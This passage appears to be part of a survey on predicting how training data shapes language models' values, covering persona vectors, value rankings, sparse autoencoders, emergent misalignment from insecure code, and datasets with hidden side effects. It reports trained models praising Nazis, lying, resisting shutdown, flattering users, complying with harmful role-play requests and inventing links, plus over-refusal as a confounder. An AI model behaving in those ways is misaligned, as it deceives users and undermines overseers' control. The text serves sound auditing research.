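The examples can come from the model itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a recipe from Chen, Arditi and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) to build vectors for 240 character traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a strong language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encouraged the trait and the other discouraged it. The researchers generated 2,400 responses of each kind, scored them from 0 to 100 for the trait, and dropped traits that the prompts did not bring out clearly. To get each remaining trait's vector, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of response.

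The resulting vector contains every systematic difference between the two sets of examples. If the deferential responses are also more formal, the vector will point partly towards formality.

### Moral directions in base models

Predicting the effect of training from the starting model makes sense only if that model already represents the value in question. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five moral foundations in seven base models, which had been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. They built each vector from about 200 short scenarios, contrasting them with others such as breaches of mere social convention. They then measured where Reddit posts that people had labelled fell along each vector. If h is a post's activation and v has length 1, the post's projection is

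s = v · h,

which grows as the post lies further in v's direction.

In every base model, posts expressing each of the five foundations scored higher on average than the comparison texts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The gap was usually widest for authority and narrowest for loyalty. These gaps are modest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random post with the foundation would score higher than a random comparison text about 69 percent of the time at the largest gap and 55 percent at the smallest. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer gave the widest gap. A single document's score is therefore weak evidence, though random errors should average out over a large dataset.

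The choice of layer can reverse the result. In the base Llama 3.1 models, the moral posts scored below the comparison texts in 33 percent of layers in the 8-billion-parameter model and 25 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, these figures fell to 4 and 3 percent. Fine-tuning had different effects in other model families, and in Qwen2.5-7B it made all five foundations harder to separate.

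Yu and colleagues checked whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding multiples of them to the models' activations (a technique called steering) while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's emphasis on the foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in Olmo 3's pretraining can still steer the fine-tuned model, so a direction found before fine-tuning can keep its meaning afterwards.

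A vector built from scenarios about breaches of authority probably indicates whether a text is about authority, regardless of which side the text takes. To predict stance, an auditor needs one set of examples that argues for deference and another that argues against it on the same questions.

### Projecting a dataset onto the vector

*Persona Vectors* introduced a score for training examples that takes the model's current behaviour into account. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) present it in *Concept Influence*, the projection difference is

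v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the dataset's response, y′ is the model's response before training, and a is the activation for a prompt and response together. The average over the dataset measures how far the dataset's responses lie from the model's own in the direction of the value.

A toy model with two activation numbers shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the first number tracks deference and the second tracks formality. Deferential examples average (4, 3) and the others average (1, −1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table applies this vector to three invented datasets.

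| Dataset | Its responses | Model's own responses | Projection of dataset | Projection of model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army regulations | (4, 2) | (3.5, 2) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Family recipes | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Letters about tax | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The army dataset has by far the highest projection, but the model already answers such questions deferentially, so training on it would change the model little. The recipes, which tell cooks to do exactly as their grandmothers did, differ much more from the model's relaxed advice. The tax letters' score of 0.8 is a false alarm, because the vector mixes deference with formality and the letters are more formal than the model's responses but no more deferential.

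Kowal and colleagues show that the formula is a simplified influence function, an older tool that estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They reach it in four steps:

1. Define the behaviour as the strength of the value, v · a, on a test prompt.
2. Ignore the curvature of the training loss, which is the most expensive part of the calculation. The influence of an example becomes v · Mg. The vector g is the direction in which the example's activations would have to move to make its response more likely, and the matrix M describes how a change learned from the training prompt carries over to the test prompt.
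3. Leave out M, which amounts to assuming that the change carries over unaltered.
4. Approximate g by the difference between the activations for the dataset's response and those for the model's own response.

Leaving out M is risky when the training data and the test concern different subjects, and the experiments support this. The researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and ranked the examples by how much they were predicted to contribute to an "evil" persona. They checked the rankings by retraining on selected examples. Projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. Projection methods were less reliable when the harmful examples were wrong solutions to math problems, a case of emergent misalignment.

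Projection difference is much faster than influence functions. It scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the curvature calculation. Projecting only the dataset's responses cut the time to 57 seconds because the model did not have to write its own, but this version sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful mathematics examples.

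### Simulating training by steering

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to simulate the trained model. It averages the activations of the training examples at each layer, then adds this average, scaled by a factor α, to the untrained model's activations while that model answers test questions. The answers are the prediction of how the trained model would respond. The table shows how often models named a particular animal, place or leader as their favourite. The training data appeared unrelated to these targets.

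| Model | Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Panda | 1.6% | 63.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | New York City | 15.2% | 17.4% | 38.6% |

The method got the direction right in five of these six cases, even though neither keyword searches nor a language model's reading of the data detected anything. But the predicted sizes are unreliable. The method predicted a modest rise in enthusiasm for Reagan when the fine-tuned model named him almost every time, and it predicted a rise for New York City in Qwen3-14B when the real figure fell sharply. Wang and colleagues also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and used the best result. If "best" means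 closest to the real outcome, an auditor could not do the same before training. The auditor also has to know which question to ask, since nothing in the method suggests testing for Reagan.

### Predicting changes in 265 values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) attempts a broader prediction, covering 265 values at once. It measures these values before and after training with a test of 43,960 queries that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues published in 2025. Each query forces an implicit choice between two values. For example, a parent might ask how to make a teenager quit a band to study, which sets achievement against independence. For each query, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample responses, ranging from strong opposition (0) to strong support (6) for each of the two values. A language model judge compares the tested model's response with these samples and scores it on both scales.

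The value with the higher position wins the query, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into a ranking. This is a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. Each value i has a score sᵢ, and the probability that it beats value j is

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

A value that leads another by one point has a 73 percent chance of winning a match between them. The scores are relative, so a value can fall in the ranking just because others rose. With 43,960 queries, each value has about 330 matches on average. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which ranks values from the same test, adds a term for queries whose wording favours one side.

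The researchers followed Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model through its training. The ranking of values changed most during fine-tuning on example responses and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on preference data. It changed little during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers a program could check. Values related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during training on examples and fell during DPO, while luxury and sexual freedom fell and then rose.

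To predict such changes, the researchers represented each training example in one of three ways:

- **Gradients:** the direction in which training on the example would push the model's activations.
- **Activations:** the dataset's response minus the model's own response, as in *Persona Vectors*, or for preference data the chosen response minus the rejected one.
- **Text embeddings:** the same kind of difference, measured with a separate embedding model from OpenAI.

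They built a vector for each value from the test's sample responses, projected every training example onto it and averaged the results. They then compared the ranking of the 265 averages with the actual changes. They used a ranking because a positive projection alone doesn't show that a value will rise. As with the tax letters, a vector may contain a general component that almost any dataset would match. *Persona Vectors* dealt with this by comparing several datasets on one vector, but a developer can use such a comparison to make a forecast only after training the model on some of those datasets.

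Most of the predictions were better than chance. Activations worked best for preference data, and text embeddings worked best for example responses. The embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code because the text looks like ordinary programming, but the activations predicted the changes moderately well, including a fall in some safety values. This is the study's best evidence that a model's activations contain information that the text alone doesn't provide.

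Using 1 percent of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the relevant signal was probably spread widely through the data. The method therefore needs little compute, but an average that barely changes when the other 99 percent is left out is unlikely to reveal how a few hundred unusual examples will affect the model.

Two of the failures show that the formula doesn't account for how the model behaved before training. In a preference dataset about harmlessness, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the formula predicted a safer model. The trained model became less safe, because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written before training. In another test, the researchers trained on 16,000 preference pairs, then swapped the chosen and rejected responses and trained again from the same starting point. The formula gives the two versions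 equal and opposite scores, but the swapped version, which favoured safety, changed the model more and in a more predictable way, apparently because reinforcing a model's existing habits is easier than reversing them.

### Refusal as a confounder

Many of the 265 values may have moved together because, in the test, the response that best supports a value such as intellectual property rights is often a refusal to help. Each value's refusal score is the share of its most supportive sample responses that are refusals. Among 12 leading models, these scores were closely related to many of the value rankings. Claude models ranked refusal-related values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low. Apparent differences in dozens of values could therefore largely reflect how often a model refuses requests.

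The same problem affects the predictions. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes for the DPO stage of Olmo 3. They attribute most of the change to Olmo refusing less often, and think their method was probably detecting just that.

Refusal alone could make the predicted and actual changes correlate. If each correlated at 0.86 with the refusal scores, they would correlate with each other at about 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, even if the predictions contained no other information about values. A fairer check would compare predicted and actual changes among values with similar refusal scores.

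*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* includes a second version of the test, with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and sample responses that were not refusals. Changes in values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly, which suggests a broader tendency towards caution. The paper's predictions sometimes did better than refusal scores alone, and they could indicate whether refusal would rise or fall, which the scores cannot. The paper nevertheless calls its results "somewhat inconclusive", which is fair, because the method detects one or two broad tendencies much better than it distinguishes individual values.

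### Finding features without a list of values

The methods so far require a list of values or behaviours. Sparse autoencoders can suggest what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a few ingredients:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the text, and b is a constant. Training makes almost all the strengths zero for any given text, which encourages each feature to represent something specific. A person or a language model then examines the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. In one model that Yu and colleagues studied, the features related to care formed separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress, which moral foundations theory doesn't distinguish.

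In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this technique to preference data, using the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses in each pair. They learned 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair, and estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. The table shows some features that concern values or tone.

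| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| PRISM | Gives definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

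The first row comes from the dataset in which Obi and colleagues found almost identical value profiles for chosen and rejected conversations. Comparing the responses directly reveals a preference that those profiles did not show. The table also suggests that a developer who mixes Anthropic's data with LMArena's may be training a model on contradictory preferences about refusal.

The features still need interpretation. Annotators who rejected responses about sustainability may care about the environment but dislike environmental advice they didn't ask for. Movva and colleagues point out that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

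They also distinguish the preferences that annotators express from those that a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, votes can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional answers. In PRISM, pairs often differ in whether the model engages with a sensitive topic. Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instructions, but its pairs differ more in content, probably because one model was asked for four responses with diverse values. An auditor can check how the responses in each pair differ before anyone pays for votes.

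Because this method uses a separate embedding model, its results are the same whichever model a developer trains. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead took features from the activations of the model they were about to train, then trained it to test their predictions.

### Comparing chosen with rejected responses

Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example responses, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer. Single features can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to activate together. For example, one group might cover refusals and another religious doctrine.

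Their main method first clusters the preference pairs by the features that appear in either response. Two pairs about weapons can therefore share a cluster even if the chosen response refuses in one and complies in the other. If the clusters were instead based on which response had a feature, they would already separate the pairs by the preference the method is meant to measure.

Within each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over a group of features gives the pair's score, u. For each combination of a cluster and a feature group, the researchers then calculate

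Δ = mean of u inside the cluster − mean of u outside it.

Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 pairs about dangerous requests. A refusal feature appears only in the chosen response in 100 pairs and only in the rejected response in 500, so the mean within the cluster is (100 − 500)/1,000 = −0.4. If the mean in the rest of the dataset is 0.05, Δ is −0.45, and the researchers would predict that training will make the model refuse such requests less often.

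Subtracting the outside mean removes patterns that run through the whole dataset, such as any tendency of chosen responses to activate more features just because they are longer. But it can also make the sign of Δ misleading. If the mean is −0.1 inside the cluster and −0.3 outside, Δ is +0.2, even though the chosen responses in the cluster still refuse less often than the rejected ones. An auditor therefore needs both means to interpret Δ. To guard against chance results, the researchers kept only combinations for which Δ had the same sign in both halves of the data.

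Another version first groups prompts with similar features, then tests whether the chosen responses to those prompts differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. This can separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless requests for advice.

The researchers then trained the model on the preference pairs with DPO. They generated responses to Dolci's prompts before and after training and measured how much each group of features had changed. The response view's predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt view's explained 58 percent. The prompt view probably did worse because its clusters often cover only about 0.1 percent of the data, or about 260 pairs.

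An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy in two respects. The prompts came from the training dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar questions. The test also used the same features to make the predictions and to measure the results, so a prediction could still have counted as a success if a feature labelled "refusal" really detected apologies.

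Separate safety tests provide better evidence for the most important finding, that Dolci trains models to comply with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives examples from the data. In one pair, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, in the role of a rogue AI, to find a dealer who can supply a substance in discreet packaging. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models complied with harmful requests more often on standard tests. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so the training seems to have weakened refusal in general. The fall in Olmo's safety values during DPO is consistent with these results. Goodfire, whose researchers worked on *Predictive Data Debugging*, is building the method into a commercial platform.

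The prompt view uncovered problems that nobody would have thought to test for. After DPO, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. It invented web links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects. It also became quick to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior that no standard value scheme would cover. It learned this from a cluster of pairs that rewarded such stories over polite refusals.

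### What these methods need

An auditor needs the model's weights to read its activations, which rules out outside audits of most commercial models. Substituting an open model is risky, because projection difference depends on what the model would have written itself, and a substitute may write something different. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. At the speed Kowal and colleagues report, computing projection difference would take about three and a half days for the 2.1 million example responses in the Olmo 3 recipe, or 50 minutes for a 1 percent sample.

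Value vectors also require a list of values and good examples of each. Sparse autoencoders don't need the list, but someone still has to decide what their features mean and which ones matter.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the training settings as well as the data and the starting model. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how far the behaviour spread to others. For the same level of unsafe behaviour in the training subject, the behaviour spread less when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. A projection calculated before training gives the same prediction in both cases.

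The same study suggests an alternative for developers who can afford some training runs. If p is the rate of a behaviour in the training subject and q is the rate in another subject, then

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues estimated the constants from four models and used them to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattering ones. Unlike the activation methods, this requires training the new model and measuring its behaviour in the first subject.

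Researchers can only judge these methods by comparing their predictions with the trained model's measured behaviour, so they need a reliable test of that behaviour. The refusal problem shows how a flawed test can make a method look better than it is. To test predictions about honesty, for example, a developer needs questions that a model can answer dishonestly without refusing and honestly without sounding cautious. Otherwise, a method could score well by predicting caution alone.

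## Datasets whose effects do not show in their content

An auditor can describe a fine-tuning dataset accurately and still fail to predict how it will change a model. Training on flawed code has led models to praise Nazis, and training on old bird names has led one to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. Such unexpected effects are the main limit on what anyone can learn by reading training data.

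### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broader and more extreme bad behaviour, emergent misalignment.

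How often it happens depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of 20 percent came from eight questions Betley's team picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions the team fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

The value schemes in earlier sections would have given no warning. The dataset contains hardly any normative text, so a moral word list or a moral foundations classifier would find almost nothing. A programmer reviewing the code would notice the flaws but would have little reason to expect a model trained on it to praise Nazis.

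Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One had the same requests but secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The second control's responses are identical to those in the harmful dataset, so an auditor who labels only the responses would give both datasets the same value profile.

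Later tests made the teaching control look less harmless. Dubiński and colleagues reworded the test questions to resemble the control's training requests, for example by adding that the answer was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never did so with the original wording. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent, so the effect varies between models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats the control's harmlessness as a matter of degree instead of treating the control as a clean baseline.

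Adding harmless data to a harmful dataset can hide misalignment without removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When they told the same model to write its answers inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3 percent. In another dataset, 20 percent of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model trained on it gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A value profile would list the bad material as a minority of the data but would not show which situations lead to misaligned answers.

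### Bird names and biographical facts

Unlike insecure code, some datasets contain nothing objectionable. In a second project, Betley and others trained a model on outdated bird names, and it took on a nineteenth-century persona. The only clue to this effect in the data is that all the names are old.

Owain Evans, who worked on both projects, described a more alarming case to Qureshi (2026). The team wrote 90 answers to harmless personal questions, such as the assistant's favourite soup or composer. The answers all fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, but they left out his name and his politics. The trained model identified itself as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples, and only the 90 personal questions included an instruction to answer in a distinctive format. GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in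 31 percent of its responses when a question about its name included that instruction, and behaved normally otherwise.

An auditor who labels the examples one at a time cannot tell whom they describe. Many people like Wagner, but very few match all 90 answers, so the auditor would have to consider the whole dataset together and then recognise the person. Evans thinks a human might guess Hitler, but the team got similar results with early US presidents, whose favourite foods few auditors would know.

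In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output acquires one of that model's traits, even though the output never mentions the trait or visibly hints at it.

### How well people and models predict side effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, by researchers at Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, presents 6,575 datasets whose effects do not show in their content. Each has about 150 prompts and responses and makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, which include recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and adopting a nineteenth-century persona. One dataset consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. The researchers searched for these datasets deliberately, so the collection doesn't show how often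 ordinary data has such effects.

The team asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets from a set of 64 and choose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. Four researchers failed an attention check, which left 21 people and 168 predictions. Participants saw ten examples from each dataset, could open the rest, and typically spent 2.6 minutes per dataset.

Most datasets caused several behaviours, so the team counted an answer as correct if it named any of them. Under this rule, a random guess was right half the time. The table also shows a stricter score, which accepts only the behaviour the dataset was meant to produce. The last row shows the score for giving the same answer every time.

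| | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

The researchers were right in 63 percent of their 168 predictions, only a little better than chance, with a margin of error of about seven points. They were right more often when they felt confident.

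GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did much better, but its score of 86 percent overstates how well it did. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67 percent of the datasets. Giving that answer every time without reading anything would have beaten the human experts. The team suspects that fine-tuning on almost any of these datasets makes a model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often refused or answered with a disclaimer. As with the refusal problem in the previous section, a broad change in willingness to answer can look like a change in a specific value. The stricter score of 57 percent is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol learned something from the text.

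The side effects often carried over to other models. The team had found every dataset by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 72 percent of the datasets also affected all five other models they tried, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The effects of the most surprising datasets carried over less often. Of the datasets whose effect all three AI auditors failed to identify, 53 percent affected all five models, compared with 84 percent of those whose effect the auditors identified correctly. Some effects did not recur when the team trained on the same dataset again, so a single training run can also mislead an auditor.

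### Alignment forecasting

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns the problem into a forecasting exercise with more than 5,000 questions. Each question specifies a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless data would. To find the true answers, the researchers trained 17 models on 32 datasets and tested the trained models with 200 multiple-choice questions about each of 16 failures.

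Frontier models did poorly when shown 100 training examples and asked for a probability. Their AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 (guessing would score 0.5). Models asked to predict the effects of their own training scored 0.45.

The researchers got better results by dividing the task. An AI agent searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how strongly those patterns push towards each failure. A simple statistical model then combines four numbers:

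- how often the failure arose in earlier training runs
- how often the model already shows it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any failure at all

This forecaster reached an AUC of 0.80 on datasets and models it had not encountered, including the five most capable models in the study. Its probabilities were also more accurate than a constant forecast, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (lower is better). Failures increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always forecasting 22 percent would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The forecaster scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

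The statistical model relies almost entirely on the last of the four numbers, so it seems to work mainly by detecting that a dataset is bad in some way, and much less by predicting which value will change. This approach suits the benchmark because many of its datasets contain deliberate misconduct, which the researchers disguised well enough to pass a safety monitor. The agent would probably find little to report in a harmless-looking dataset, such as a list of old bird names.

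Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for behaviour in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove examples from UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations, the trained models usually chose fewer misaligned options. But in longer, open-ended tests of GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Persona selection

A theory of why these effects occur could help auditors. According to the persona selection account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning changes which of them it plays as the assistant. In Evans's version, this choice depends on which characters are common in pretraining data. The insecure code fits a character who sabotages code but is otherwise ethical just as well as it fits one who is malicious in general. The model settles on the generally malicious character because that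 kind is familiar from fiction and history, while the other would be very strange.

Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in light of evidence, makes the argument easier to follow. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing a hidden flaw | Probability after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99.899% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Malicious about everything | 0.1% | 90% | 98.9% |
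| Malicious only about code | 0.001% | 90% | 1.0% |

The examples quickly rule out the helpful character but leave the odds between the other two at 100 to 1. In the teaching control, a helpful assistant would also write the flawed code because the user asked for it. If all three characters are equally likely to write it, the examples leave the probabilities unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the Hitler dataset. Each answer makes one person slightly more likely, and 90 answers together leave few alternatives. Real training does not perform this calculation, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers far less often than 99 percent of the time, so the example explains only the direction of the effect.

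Studies of models' internal features support the account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o. The feature that best steered the model towards misalignment, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

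If this account is right, an auditor should ask what kind of person would have written all the responses in a dataset, given what the users asked for. For insecure code, that person is someone who deceives people who trust them. The auditor should also look for facts that together point to a particular person, period or group, even if each fact is harmless on its own.

### Ordinary learning from the data

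Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model learns from its training examples in the usual way and applies what it learned most strongly to similar prompts. They reject the idea that the model switches to a general evil persona.

To test this, they trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the distance

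1 − cos(h, c),

where h is the prompt's activation in the model before training and c is the average activation of the training prompts. A language model scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. The greater the distance, the less evil the answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The models showed almost no such pattern before training (−0.07).

The correlation overstates how well the method predicts individual answers, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the layer that worked best. In the three advice datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer. This was not true of the insecure code dataset, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

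Other experiments in the study show how much a dataset's effect depends on its form. The researchers rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice. This reduced misalignment by about half on average. They also tested whether different datasets create the same internal direction for misalignment, by taking the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice. If the datasets shared a direction, this should have repaired the second model, but its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

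These results are strong evidence against a single evil persona that appears everywhere, but weaker evidence against personas in general, because a model could adopt a character only in some contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest. Distance helps predict where the bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code makes a model praise Nazis when nothing in the data praises them. The persona account offers a reason for that, but it is less able to explain why the format of the data matters so much.

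The ordinary-learning account gives an auditor reason to focus on the prompts rather than the character of the responses. The auditor should find out which real questions the model represents as similar to the training prompts and test those most heavily. Unlike the projections onto value vectors described earlier, this needs no list of values, but it needs the model's weights. Distance in the model's representations also failed to predict how answers would change when Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it, so the auditor should try several wordings of each question.

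### Training a small model first

An auditor cannot yet use either theory to predict what an unfamiliar dataset will do. In practice, the auditor can instead train a small model on the data and test it before the full run. The tests have to go well beyond the subject of the data. For a dataset of recipes, they might include questions about politics, honesty, shutdown, the current year and the assistant's name. Some questions should use the topic and format of the training examples, since ordinary questions missed the effects of the poisonous fish recipes.

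The auditor also needs a comparison, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore counted a model as misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code did. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, and three of their 12 open models showed the effect in only one run.

Detecting rare misalignment requires sampling many answers. If none of n independent answers is misaligned, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Finding no misalignment in 300 answers therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent at that confidence level. Evans worries about rates as low as 1 in 1,000 for a product with a billion users, and ruling those out would take about 3,000 answers with no misalignment for each kind of prompt.

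A bad result in a small model is a useful warning, since 82 percent of the Transluce and Berkeley datasets also affected a model eight times larger than the one used to find them. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because a dataset may affect only larger models. The team kept only datasets that affected the small model, so its figures don't measure how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in only two of their 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Li and colleagues did get harmful answers from models of about 30 billion parameters trained on insecure code, but with different questions and a different scoring method.

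A dataset's effect depends on which version of a model is trained, as well as on the model's size. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. So if the small model passes, a developer can repeat the test on a copy of the model they intend to train, before anyone uses it.

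That second trial should run for as long as the planned training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. A trial that stopped at step 8 would have missed it.

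## Changing pretraining data to change a model's values

Researchers can test whether pretraining data gives a model its values by changing the data, training a new model and comparing it with one trained on the original data. This is expensive, so researchers have run few such experiments, and most change only a small part of the data. Adding documents usually shifts a model's answers in the intended direction on questions that resemble those documents. Results differ on whether the shift extends to other situations and survives later training.

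### Partisan text in early models

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) took two small pretrained models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued training them on political text. They compiled six similarly sized collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and Reddit. They used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text to avoid creating hateful models.

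They then tested each model on the 62 statements of the political compass test, which produces a social and an economic score. Both run from −10 (liberal or left-wing) to 10 (conservative or right-wing). RoBERTa is designed to fill in blanks, so the researchers had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "refute".

The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on. Training on left-wing Reddit posts caused the most striking change, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

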